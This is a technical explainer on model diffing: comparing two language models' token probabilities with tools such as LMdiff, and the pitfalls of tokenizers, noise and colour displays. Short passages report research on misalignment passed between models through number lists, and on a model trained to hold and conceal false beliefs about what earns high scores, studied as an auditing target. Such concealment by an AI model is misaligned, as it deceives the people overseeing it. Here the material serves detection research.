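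A single token can also change what a model does as an agent carrying out a multi-step task. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) made agents branch at single tokens, chosen partly because the model in training and its teacher disagreed there. The first changed action came roughly 12 to 18 tokens later in simulated household tasks and about two tokens later in a simulated online shop.

Averages are especially misleading when training changes few positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, two models trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same distributions as their base model, one at over 83% of positions and the other at over 98%. Both still solved far more competition maths problems than it did, and swapping tokens at a small share of positions added or removed most of that gain.

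Sorting texts by their largest difference is a better way to find such tokens than sorting by their average. LMdiff lets users filter by either. In the business-plan example, the first token has by far the largest difference.

### Thirty harmless synonyms

Now take two models, C and D, that differ only in wording. At 30 positions in a 300-token response, model C gives one of two synonyms, such as "big" rather than "large", a probability of 0.9, and model D gives the other synonym a probability of 0.9. The choice doesn't affect anything that follows.

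Each of these positions has a KL divergence of 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats. The total is about 53 nats, 650 times the total for the business-plan models, but a user moved from C to D would not notice the change.

KL divergence correctly measures how much evidence a response gives, on average, about which model wrote it, but this is different from measuring whether the models treat users differently. Someone who counted the 30 word choices could tell C from D with less than one mistake in a million responses, while someone guessing between A and B from the opening word would be right only 60% of the time.

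If one pair of models had both kinds of difference, sorting tokens by divergence, largest first, would also fail. All 30 synonyms would rank above the opening word, because each has more than 20 times its divergence. A reader working down the list might reasonably conclude that finetuning had changed only the style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, where the strongest disagreements between two versions of a Gemini model were mostly about formatting.

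The example assumes that the synonyms are harmless, but this is hard to judge by reading them. *Sparse but Critical* reports that many of the tokens that spoiled a model's reasoning looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

### The size of a difference and its importance

One formula covers both examples. Let two models differ at a single position, and let $f(v)$ be the share of responses that have some trait, such as praise, when the token at that position is $v$. The trait then becomes more or less common by

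$$\sum_v \big(p_B(v) - p_A(v)\big)\, f(v)$$

A token-by-token comparison measures the first factor, the size of the difference. The second factor describes what follows each token. A difference matters when $f$ varies a lot between the tokens that gained probability and those that lost it.

For the business plan, $f$ is 1 for "Great" and 0 for "Unfortunately", so praise falls by 0.2. For a pair of synonyms, $f$ is the same for both words, so the changes of +0.8 and −0.8 cancel. The importance of a token difference also depends on the trait being studied, and to someone studying vocabulary, only the synonyms would matter.

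We can't compute $f$ from the distributions at one position, even using the clamped ranks with which Strobelt and colleagues find more interesting examples. To find out what follows from a token, we have to let the models continue from it, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

The analysis was expensive, using about a million tokens and costing about $2 for each answer. Testing only the positions where two models differ most is much cheaper, but it may miss the decisive position if that position ranks below dozens of harmless differences between synonyms.

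### Differences that nobody can read

Even an important difference can be impossible to interpret. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, a teacher model passed on its misalignment to a student model through lists of numbers. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, studied the same effect, called *subliminal learning*, with teachers that prefer owls. The effect depended on what they call *divergence tokens*, which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. These make up only about 5 to 18% of tokens, according to Schrodi and colleagues, but leaving them out of the student's training mostly removed the transfer.

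A token-by-token comparison of two such teachers would pick out these positions, but the reader would see only one number in place of another. Zur, Loftus and colleagues found in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises the probability of unrelated tokens such as "087", so a reader who saw only the increase for "087" would not think of owls.

The transfer is fragile. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it depends on LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and disappears when training updates the whole model. But the two teachers' predictions differ, and the numbers are just as hard to interpret, whether or not a student picks up the preference.

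Using a different text solves this problem. After "My favourite animal is the", the same two teachers should differ on the word "owl" itself.

### Contexts that the corpus leaves out

A reference corpus may leave out the only context in which a difference is readable, or in which it appears at all. For example, a difference that shows up in answers about animals may be missed if nobody thinks to ask about animals. Kempf and colleagues missed a model's trained assumption that its user was a woman because the assumption hardly showed on the prompts they had chosen.

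Finetuning often leaves traces in text on other subjects, such as the word "cake" in ordinary web text. Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a harder case, a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers earn high scores and then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs without targeted questions.

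Changing the corpus helped further, as Spanish text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief that answers in Spanish score better if they name a colour. This is good evidence that the corpus doesn't always have to contain the context that reveals a belief, but the researchers found no identifiable sign of many of the beliefs.

Another approach, used by Liu and colleagues, is to have the models generate the texts instead of using a fixed corpus, then correct for the fact that sampling produces some texts more often than others. This estimates how common each size of difference is across a very large space of inputs. The method suits differences that are spread widely over that space. It would almost certainly miss a change that appears only after one particular three-token phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such phrases.

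### Equal outputs with different causes

Two models can also give the same answers for different internal reasons. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* describes a teacher model that prefers owls because its system prompt tells it to, and a student model that acquired the preference in finetuning. In both, the effect is close to adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the values the model computes on its way to a prediction. The two may answer a question about animals in the same way, but without the system prompt the teacher loses its preference, while the student keeps it.

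In terms of behaviour, this is another case of a missing context, because the two models' tokens differ in conversations without the system prompt. If their next-token distributions agreed in every context, then by the chain rule they would write every response with the same probability, even if their internal computations differed.

The internal cause still matters to anyone who plans to train the models further, because the same training could affect them differently. Knowing the cause can also help in choosing which contexts to try. Kempf and colleagues think that with access to the model's internals, they could plausibly have found the assumption they missed when comparing outputs.

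## Which models can be compared fairly

The measures described so far assume that both models share a vocabulary and split a text into the same tokens. In LMdiff, Strobelt and colleagues treat two models as comparable only if the models encode every phrase identically, with special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, in the same places. Their online version had nine models in three groups, and only models in the same group were compatible. A user could compare GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, or with a GPT-2 finetuned on scientific papers, but not with a German GPT-2.

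A finetuned model usually keeps its base model's tokenizer, and the different sizes in a model family usually share one. Requiring a shared tokenizer therefore excludes few of the pairs LMdiff was designed to compare, but it rules out most comparisons between models from different developers, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

### One year in two pieces

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives the example of the year "1989", which one tokenizer may keep whole and another may split into "198" and "9". Suppose model A gives "1989" a probability of 0.10, while model B gives "198" a probability of 0.20 and then "9" a probability of 0.50. Model B then gives the whole year a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, the same as model A.

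A position-by-position comparison would miss this. It would pair A's 0.10 with B's 0.20, showing a difference in B's favour, and then pair B's "9" with whatever follows the year in A's version. The later pairs would be misaligned too. If B's vocabulary has no token for "1989", that token has no rank in B's distribution, and a KL divergence between the two distributions makes no sense.

The simplest fix is to add up the log-probabilities over a word, a line or a whole text, as long as it begins and ends at a token boundary in both models. For B, ln 0.20 + ln 0.50 is −2.30, the same as ln 0.10 for A. For whole texts, the total should be divided by the number of characters, because an average per token favours the model that uses more tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this conversion for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. Its average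 loss of 2.67 nats per token, at about 4.5 characters per token, comes to 0.85 bits per character.

Adding log-probabilities gives a log ratio for the text as written, but not the probabilities of the alternatives, so there is no top ten, entropy or divergence. The results for single words can also mislead. Suppose both models give the word "cat" probability 0.3 and "cats" 0.2. A has a token for each word, so it gives "cat" 0.3. B writes the plural as "cat" plus "s", so it gives "cat" 0.5, and then gives "s" 0.4. If the text is "cat sat", B gives "cat" a higher probability than A does, but gives "sat" a lower one because 0.4 of the probability after "cat" went to "s". These differences cancel, so the total over both words is fair, but the colours on each word would be wrong.

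### Converting both models to bytes

A more thorough repair gives the two models a common vocabulary of bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a model that predicts tokens can be converted into one that predicts bytes without changing the probability of any text.

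Cutting the text mid-word and having the model predict the next letter doesn't work. Hayase and colleagues gave OLMo2-1B the text "Hello wor", and it gave "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gave " world" a probability of 0.03. The training data always encoded " world" as a single token, so it never contained the token " wor" followed by "ld".

Their method instead lists every token sequence that the tokenizer could have produced to cover the text so far, including sequences whose last token runs past the end. For each possible next byte, it then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte. In a test of next-character prediction on 100,000 English documents, the method had a loss of 0.87 bits per character, close to the original model's 0.85, while cutting the text naively gave 6.94. The conversion is exact except for any probability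 that the model assigns to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. The method works only for byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokenizer, and needs extra computation at every byte.

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes two conversions that need less computation because they run the model only once. In its example, a model has read "Tiram" and gives the next tokens "isu", "isk" and "is" probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The text continues with "is", and the conversion has to give probabilities for the byte after that. The first method considers only the tokens that continue past "is", so "u" gets 0.8 and "k" gets 0.2. It ignores the possibility that the token ended at "is" and a new one begins, which accounts for a sixth of the three tokens' combined probability. The second method adds a special end-of-token symbol and gives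 it that sixth, which makes the conversion exact.

The end-of-token symbol works for training a small byte model to imitate one larger model. It doesn't help compare two models whose tokenizers differ, because the symbols would fall in different places for each model, recreating the original mismatch.

Bytes are also harder to read than words. If one model expects "hot" and the other "good", the difference shows at the first letter, and the remaining letters are nearly certain in both. A shift from "good" to "great" doesn't show until the second letter. Converting back to words would help, but *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) found that this takes too much computation, because it requires 30,000 to 250,000 probabilities for each token. Any approximation errors in the byte probabilities would also compound.

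### Aligning the tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken, whose paper is the basis of Anthropic's diff tool, needed to match up the internal states of models with different tokenizers. Their program reads both token sequences in parallel. When the next two tokens differ, it keeps adding a token to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the program adds "9" to "198" and finds a match.

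It then keeps only the internal state at the last token of each side, a state that is meant to reflect the whole stretch. Keeping only the last token would be wrong for probabilities, because it would pair A's 0.10 for "1989" with B's 0.50 for "9". Instead, one has to add up the log-probabilities within each stretch.

The alignment succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen, and on 99.1% for a second pair of models. Most failures were in chat-formatted texts and were usually caused by emoji, curly quotation marks and other unusual characters. The program also skips tokens that contain only white space. A comparison based on this alignment could therefore miss a change in how often a model uses emoji or starts a new paragraph, and finetuning may well change both.

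Summing each model's log-probabilities over aligned words is probably the best compromise for comparing two models on a passage. Converting their predictions to bytes is worth the extra work when the probabilities of alternative continuations also matter.

### The same text in the same format

Even with a shared tokenizer, two models' token distributions are comparable only where both models have been given the same preceding text, as in a shared-text comparison. When each model writes its own answer, the distributions are comparable up to and including the first token where the answers differ. If one model begins its answer to "Is Pluto a planet?" with "No" and the other with "Pluto", their distributions for that first token are comparable because both models have been given only the question. Comparing later tokens requires one model to score the other's answer.

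Prompt format can also make a comparison unfair, though less visibly. Chat models receive a conversation in a *chat template*, which adds markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model is trained mostly on web pages, books and code, and its training data may not contain those markers. If a base model and its chat version both score a conversation in the template, some of the difference between their scores will come only from the chat version's training on the format.

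Giving both models plain text avoids the chat template's markers, but the chat model isn't normally used that way. Giving each model its own format matches the input it was trained on, but then the preceding tokens differ. Running the comparison both with and without the template is a sensible check, and any difference that appears only with the template is suspect.

Two chat models can need different formats too. *System1-Arena* (2026) asks open models short questions and reads the probability of each possible answer at the start of the reply. It uses an ordinary chat template for most of the models, but it gives OpenAI's GPT-OSS its own format and reads the answer only after the model has written some reasoning. GPT-OSS's answer therefore follows reasoning text that the other models don't have. *System1-Arena* also adds the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes", so that a difference in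 capitalization isn't mistaken for a difference in the answer.

### What providers return

Anyone who can download a model's weights can run it and get every logit. For models behind a commercial interface, the provider decides what to return, and the leading providers now return less than they used to. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveys the main closed models. The table combines that survey with two OpenAI guides, *Using GPT-5.2* and *Using GPT-6.2*.

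| Model | Log-probabilities returned at each position |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Top 20 |
| GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Top 5, depending on settings |
| GPT-6.2 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

GPT-5.2 returns log-probabilities only when reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it replies, is switched off. The limit of five may not be firm, since a user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that a request for 20 succeeded with GPT-5.4. The guide to GPT-6.2 tells developers to remove log-probability requests and to switch to low reasoning where they had used none.

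Log-probabilities alone would not make a comparison of two reasoning models fully fair. Each model's reply depends on its reasoning, which changes from run to run and is often hidden from outsiders, so the two models would not be predicting from the same text.

Some other providers return more log-probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek's interface and a hosted version of Moonshot's Kimi as returning up to 20 per position, though it warns that some of DeepSeek's reasoning models may not. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried 710 working endpoints (each one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and got log-probabilities from 164 of them (23%).

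Even the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens don't allow an ordinary shared-text comparison if they are available only for text the model itself writes. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) faced this limit with closed models, so it asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a yes-or-no question about each text and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. It calls this a weaker substitute, and it had to drop a few cases because "yes" or "no" wasn't among the tokens returned.

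One could also send a text piece by piece and ask for a single token each time. A 300-token text would take about 300 requests, and the true next token might not be in the top 20. A chat model would also treat each piece as a message to answer rather than a text to continue.

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, points out that a provider can also adjust the logits after the model has computed them, for example to add a hidden watermark. A provider can turn one distribution into any other that uses the same tokens by adding to each token's logit the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. An outsider who finds a difference between two commercial services therefore can't tell whether it comes from the models or from the software around them. The argument is theoretical, and Camargo doesn't claim to have caught a provider steering its answers.

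### The noise floor

The same model can give slightly different probabilities for the same text. Computers round after each calculation, so the result depends on the order in which they add numbers, and that order can change with the other requests a server is handling. Providers also spread requests over different machines. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and saw the log-probabilities of the next token fluctuate around their averages.

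These variations set a *noise floor*, below which a difference between two models is meaningless. Comparing a model with itself gives an estimate of this floor. Chauvin and colleagues did this for five open models, taking ten readings from each of two identical copies and measuring the gap between their average log-probabilities. They repeated this 1,000 times for each model to see how large the gap gets by chance. They then compared each model with 58 altered versions of it, made by finetuning, adding random noise or deleting weights.

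A randomly chosen altered version showed a larger gap than an unaltered copy about 91.5% of the time. The method could detect a single step of ordinary finetuning on one conversation. LoRA finetuning was harder to detect because it changes the weights much less. In one small Qwen model, the change after one LoRA step was about 3,000 times smaller than after one step of ordinary finetuning.

So the noise is small enough to remove by averaging. But a single finetuning step is unlikely to change anything a user would notice, so a difference above the noise floor is only evidence that something changed.

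The noise floor also depends on the measure, so each measure needs its own self-comparison. Suppose rounding raises one token's logit by 0.05. If the token's probability was 0.5, it rises to about 0.512, and if it was 0.001, it rises to about 0.00105. The difference in probability is larger in the first case, but the log ratio is about twice as large in the second. Far down the ranking, where thousands of tokens have nearly equal logits, the same change could move a token hundreds of places.

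Rounding error matters most in a search of a large corpus for the biggest differences, because the search also picks out the largest rounding errors. The 50 most extreme passages from comparing two models should be compared with the 50 most extreme from running one model twice, with the texts batched differently each time.

Quantization can cause much larger differences, and Dutta and colleagues found that these can be big enough to change answers. If a provider serves the base model at full precision and the finetuned model in a quantized version, some of the apparent effect of finetuning will come from quantization. Running both at the same precision avoids this. Where that isn't possible, comparing the base model with a quantized copy of itself shows roughly how much of the difference to attribute to quantization.

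A service can also change while someone is studying it. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted only changes that moved the average log-probability by more than 1.0, enough to make a typical token 2.7 times more or less likely. Of the 37, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Someone who measures one model in March and the other in June may mistake such a change for a difference between the models, so alternating requests between the two is safer.

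## How the differences are displayed

Two models scoring a 300-token text produce about 600 probabilities and 600 ranks, plus two lists of likely alternatives at every position, which is too much to read as a table. LMdiff's interface lets a reader start with a whole corpus, then narrow to one text and then to a single token.

### LMdiff's screen

The user chooses two models. Red stands for the first and blue for the second. The user then types a text or picks one from a list of snippets on which the models differ most.

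The list comes with a histogram of the chosen measure across the whole corpus. Each snippet counts once, and short black lines mark the most extreme ones. The histogram shows how typical those snippets are. If most of the corpus lies well to one side of zero, one model predicts nearly everything better, and the extreme snippets show the same difference more strongly. If most of the corpus lies near zero and the black lines are far out, the extreme snippets are exceptions, and generalising from them is risky.

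After the user picks a text, LMdiff draws step plots of each token's probability and rank, with one line per model. The plots show each model's actual values, which the difference alone does not. For example, the difference in probability is zero if both models predicted a token and gave it 0.95, but also if neither predicted it and both gave it 0.001.

LMdiff then colours the text by a measure the user chooses. A token is red if the first model gave it the higher probability or better rank, blue if the second did, and white if there is little or no difference. In the soup example, with the base model first and the finetuned model second, "good" would be blue, "hot" red and "cold" white. Pointing at a token in the text highlights it in the step plots, which helps the user find tokens whose probability changed but whose rank didn't.

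A second histogram shows how the differences are distributed within this one text. If they fall clearly towards one side of zero, Strobelt and colleagues take this as a sign that one model reproduces the text better. The histogram can show small, consistent differences that are hard to see in the colours. Suppose the first model gives each of a text's 200 tokens a probability of 0.50 and the second gives each 0.52. Every token would look almost white, but the whole text would be about 2,500 times more likely under the second model. In the histogram, all 200 tokens would fall on the same side of zero.

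Clicking a token pins a panel to the bottom of the screen. The panel shows all the difference measures for that token and both models' top predictions, so the reader can see which words, if any, each model ranked above the one in the text. In Strobelt and colleagues' example, the word "that" is first in one model's list and second in the other's. Users can pin several tokens to compare them.

### Six corpora, nine models and stored predictions

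The online version of LMdiff offered six corpora:

| Corpus | Contents |
|---|---|
| WinoBias | 3,160 sentences for studying gender bias |
| CommonsenseQA | 12,102 questions, each joined to its correct answer |
| MRPC | 5,801 pairs of sentences from news articles |
| GPT2-GEN | Texts generated by a GPT-2 model |
| Short Jokes | 231,657 jokes |
| BioLang | 12 million abstracts and captions from biomedical papers |

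Four of the nine models were versions of the English GPT-2, two were German GPT-2s, and three belonged to the BERT family, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. Only models within a group are compatible, so a user could compare ten pairs.

The system is fast because it runs each model over each corpus in advance and stores the results. For every token, the stored file holds the probability and rank the model gave it, along with the model's ten most likely tokens and their probabilities. Comparing two models takes seconds, because the system only has to subtract one file from the other. Adding a fifth English GPT-2 would take one run per corpus and make four new comparisons possible. The stored top ten tokens are enough for everything on the screen, but not for calculating an exact KL divergence, which requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. When a user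 types in a new text, the system has to run both models on it before it can compare them.

Users can also install the software and add their own models and texts. The instructions from Strobelt and colleagues ask for a plain text file with one phrase per line. The software treats each line as a separate text, so a difference that depends on an earlier line won't appear. It also loads the whole file into memory, which limits the size of the corpus. One example pair in the instructions is a mistake, because it matches a DistilBERT that distinguishes capital letters with one that doesn't, and the two have different vocabularies. As of September 2025, the developers had last updated the code in December 2023.

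### AlignTDS: one answer in three colours

The more specialised AlignTDS web demos mark where an *aligned* model, one finetuned to act as a helpful and harmless assistant, departs from its base model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), the aligned model answered a question, always choosing its most probable token, and the base model then scored the same answer. The demos colour each token by its rank in the base model's list. A token is "unshifted" if the base model also ranked it first, "marginal" if it came second or third, and "shifted" if it came lower.

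Three colours are easier to take in than a continuous scale, and a reader can quickly skip the unshifted text. However, small differences in probability can decide the colour. In one demo, the aligned model describes the two creators of Superman as "comic book artists and writers". Where it wrote "artists", it gave that word a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model ranked "writers" first, at 58%, and "artists" third, at 13%, so the position is marginal. If the aligned model had given "writers" a slightly higher probability than "artists", it would have written "writers", and the position would have been unshifted.

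The classes also hide large differences. A token with rank 4 in the base model has the same colour as one with rank 4,000, and a token whose probability went from 30% to 99% is classed as unshifted if it ranked first in both models. Readers who suspect such a difference can click a token to see both models' top five tokens with their probabilities.

Below the lists, the demo prints the exact text each model received, so readers can see how the inputs differ. The base model gets the question under a plain heading, while the aligned model gets it in its official chat template with a long instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe. When the aligned answer opens with "Thank you for asking!", some of that politeness may therefore come from the instruction rather than the finetuning.

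Colours also apply to tokens, which don't always match words. On an Allen Institute for AI demo page about the rules of kickball, "Kickball" at the start of a sentence is split into "K", "ick" and "ball", so one word could have three colours. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives each word one colour by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens, but this can make an unexpected word look ordinary. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the next two are certain, the word has a probability of 0.1, but the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.46.

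### LLMbench: two answers side by side

LLMbench shows two models' own answers side by side, along with the probabilities that each model gave to its own tokens. Other tools compare finished answers without looking at probabilities. For example, Google's LLM Comparator relies on ratings, and the system in *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) trains classifiers to tell models apart by the tokens in their programs.

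The main display is a heatmap over each answer. Tokens with a probability above about 70% have no colour, and less probable ones run from pale yellow to deep red. The colours show how uncertain each model was about its own text, so the reader has to compare the two sides by eye. One optional band plots both models' entropy as curves along the answer. Another shows each answer as a grid of coloured cells, one per token, so that long uncertain passages stand out. A third draws entropy as a landscape with its five highest peaks labelled.

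Three buttons take the reader to particular positions in the text. "Uncertain" goes to the positions with the highest entropy, "Forks" to those where the chosen token had a probability below 70%, and "Diverge" to those where the two answers have different tokens. In Berry's example about the Calvino essay, the buttons cover 399, 174 and 281 positions respectively. The first answer is 399 tokens long, so "Uncertain" seems to include every position in it.

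The count of 281 positions where the tokens differ is a poor measure of how much the models disagree. One of Berry's screenshots gives the answers' lengths as 399 and 287 tokens, while another gives 398 and 267. Only the first pair is consistent with the count, because two texts can't differ at 281 shared positions if one has only 267 tokens. With 287 shared positions, the answers have the same token at only six.

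Two unrelated English texts would score almost as badly. The comma, the full stop and "the" each make up roughly 5% of ordinary text, so two texts will have the same token at about one position in a hundred by chance, or three in 287. Even near-identical answers can score badly. If one answer were a copy of the other with "Sure" added at the start, every later token would be one place off, and almost all positions would count as divergent.

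Only the first of the 281 positions comes after the same text in both answers. At position 26, for example, Gemini had just written "particularly" in a sentence about the essay's themes, and its leading options were "the", "through", "in", "concerning" and "themes". GPT-4o had just written that Calvino gave the lecture at the University of Turin, and its main options were "and" and a full stop. Berry treats this mismatch as a finding in itself, since it shows that the two answers are organised differently. Berry also warns that the two models cut text into tokens differently, which adds to the mismatch. The two entropy curves are mismatched in the same way, because the tool lines them up by token position.

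An entropy calculated from only the listed tokens can understate a model's uncertainty. Berry's tool gives 2.315 bits for Gemini at position 26, where the five listed tokens have a combined probability of only 65%. This figure matches the entropy of those five tokens after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The entropy of the whole distribution must be at least 2.98 bits, because the remaining 35% is spread over tokens that are each no more probable than the fifth. An entropy over five tokens can't exceed 2.32 bits, so Gemini's figure is close to the maximum, and a position with hundreds of plausible continuations would look no more uncertain than one with five. The problem hardly affects GPT-4o, because its five tokens cover over 99% of the probability.

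### What the colours hide

The same colour means different things in different tools. Red marks a token ranked between 101 and 1,000 in GLTR, a token with a low probability in LLMbench, and a token that the first model favours in LMdiff. Someone used to GLTR or LLMbench could easily think that red in LMdiff marks an unlikely token.

The colour scale affects how large the differences look. If the strongest colour always stands for a probability difference of 1, a difference of 0.05 is barely visible. Giving the strongest colour to the largest difference in each text makes small differences visible, but then a text on which the models nearly agree looks as vivid as one on which they differ greatly. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) uses one scale for a whole dataset, multiplying all the values so that the largest,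 0.405, gets full colour. This keeps texts within the dataset comparable, and a corpus comparison could do the same.

Without a limit, the colour scale has to stretch to fit the largest rank difference. If one rare name differs by 9,000 places, a token that moves from rank 1 to rank 5 gets less than a two-thousandth of the full colour. With ranks clamped at 50, the largest possible difference is 49 places, and the same token gets about 8%. However, clamping also turns the rare name white if both models rank it worse than 50th. White can therefore mean that both models predicted the token well, that both predicted it equally badly, or that the clamp removed the difference. The step plots help to separate the first two cases, and the unclamped ranks show the third.

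Displays that highlight only some tokens have a similar problem, because a threshold can separate tokens with nearly equal probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes an experiment that highlighted tokens in computer code if the model had given them a probability below 0.694. The researchers chose this threshold because it highlighted about as many characters (205) as a rival method did (203). This made the comparison between the methods fair, but it also meant that a token with a probability of 0.69 would be highlighted and one with a probability of 0.70 would not.

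A more basic limitation is that LMdiff's colours describe only the token that appears in the text. In "The soup was cold", all three measures leave "cold" white, even though the two models have swapped top predictions. Colouring by KL divergence would mark the position, but the colour would fall on "cold", which both models rated equally. A reader might then think finetuning had changed how the model describes cold soup.

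Jacob and Santiago ran into this limit when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, shading each token by KL divergence. In the chat model's reply to an inappropriate request, the word "you" stood out. The shading showed that the models disagreed there, but not that the base model gave a quotation mark 99% probability. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, it translated the phrase in the request 92% of the time, compared with 71% when it continued from "you".

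A table accompanies the shading. Each row shows a stretch of text, both models' top tokens, and the three tokens that the chat model raised most and the two it lowered most, measured by each token's contribution to the KL divergence. In three of the rows for one feature inside the model, the most lowered token was "concerns". The chat model hadn't written that word in those places, so shading its text could not have revealed this change. The table takes more room than shading, and a reader can study only a few dozen rows, but it works well for positions already found through the shading.

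### How people read coloured words

There seems to be no published user study of text coloured by the difference between two language models. Strobelt and colleagues support LMdiff with case studies, and the students who tried GLTR saw token ranks from only one model. The nearest evidence comes from research on *saliency* displays, which colour words by how much they influenced a single model's decision.

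Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short reviews each, with words in shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each review had been to the model. The shades were random, so readers had no good reason to judge by anything but colour. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. They rated words of the same shade as less important in longer sentences. Some people's comments suggest that they distinguished sharply between very pale words and words that looked uncoloured, although the scores behind the shades had no such break.

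Jacovi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences and found that a word's importance rating also depended on the colours of the words beside it. With random shades, a strongly coloured word made an unrelated neighbour seem less important, but it could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". Some of these effects reversed when the shades came from a real model, so there is no simple correction.

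These biases probably affect readers of LMdiff too, since its colours also fill the space behind words of different lengths. They would make a long technical term seem to matter more than a short word such as "not", even if the models differed equally on both. Schuff and colleagues found that replacing the colours with bars removed the effect of word length, though not most of the other biases. LMdiff's step plots also show the values outside the text, and a reader can use them to check an impression from the colours.

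Strong colour attracts attention whether or not the difference it marks is important. In a coloured display, a reader would first notice the formatting differences that Kempf and colleagues found, such as markers for formulas and headings. Hiding formatting tokens makes other differences easier to see, but sometimes it also hides the change that finetuning made.

Colour can also affect readers' decisions without improving them. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw each word shaded by the model's uncertainty agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no shading. They were no more accurate, at 64.8% compared with 65.7%. The result may not transfer directly to LMdiff, because its users aren't deciding whether to believe the text, but it shows that readers can respond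 to token colours in ways the designers didn't intend.

*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of display, a graph of branching words that merges many answers from a language model, against a plain list of the answers. People judging which of two sets of answers was more varied were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph. But when 40 people looked for specific differences between the answers to two prompts, such as which prompt produced a certain name more often, they were 10 percentage points more accurate with the list. This supports using LMdiff's histograms for an overall impression and reading the texts themselves before settling on a hypothesis.

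## How the texts are chosen

LMdiff ranks every text in a corpus by how much the two models differ on it, then suggests snippets from the top of the ranking. Few users look beyond these suggestions, so the ranking largely determines which hypotheses they can form. Combining the token differences in another way, or using another corpus, can put entirely different texts at the top.

### From token differences to a top 50

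Strobelt and colleagues' software starts from the stored scores that both models gave every token in the corpus. At each token, it subtracts one model's probability, rank or clamped rank from the other's. It then combines the differences within each text into one number, such as their mean, median, upper quartile or the average of the few largest (the "top-k"). It sorts the texts by that number and presents the 50 highest for each measure.

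The way the software combines the differences matters more than it may seem. Suppose a corpus has three texts of ten tokens each, with these differences in probability:

| Text | Differences at its ten tokens | Mean | Maximum | Average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 at all ten | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 at one, 0.02 at nine | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 at three, 0 at seven | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

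Text 1 ranks first by the mean, text 2 by the maximum, and text 3 by the average of the top three. Text 1 might reflect a difference in style or subject, since such a difference runs through the whole text. Text 2 could contain a name that one model no longer predicts well, and text 3 a phrase that only one model predicts well. Someone who sorts only by the mean may never see the name in text 2.

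All the differences in the table have the same sign. If a text had +0.50 at five tokens and −0.50 at the other five, the mean would be zero, although the models disagree strongly at every token. Averaging the absolute differences would move this text to the top of the ranking, but the score would no longer show which model gives the text a higher probability.

A text's length also affects its rank. If one token in 100 has a difference above 0.9, a ten-token text has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a 300-token text has about a 95% chance, so sorting by the maximum favours long texts. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over 300, so short texts are favoured when sorting by the mean. Comparing texts of equal length avoids both problems.

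A fixed list of 50 texts also covers a different share of each corpus. It is the top 1.6% of the 3,160 WinoBias sentences but the top 0.0004% of BioLang's 12 million texts. The top texts in a larger corpus are stranger, and more of their lead over the rest is likely to be due to chance.

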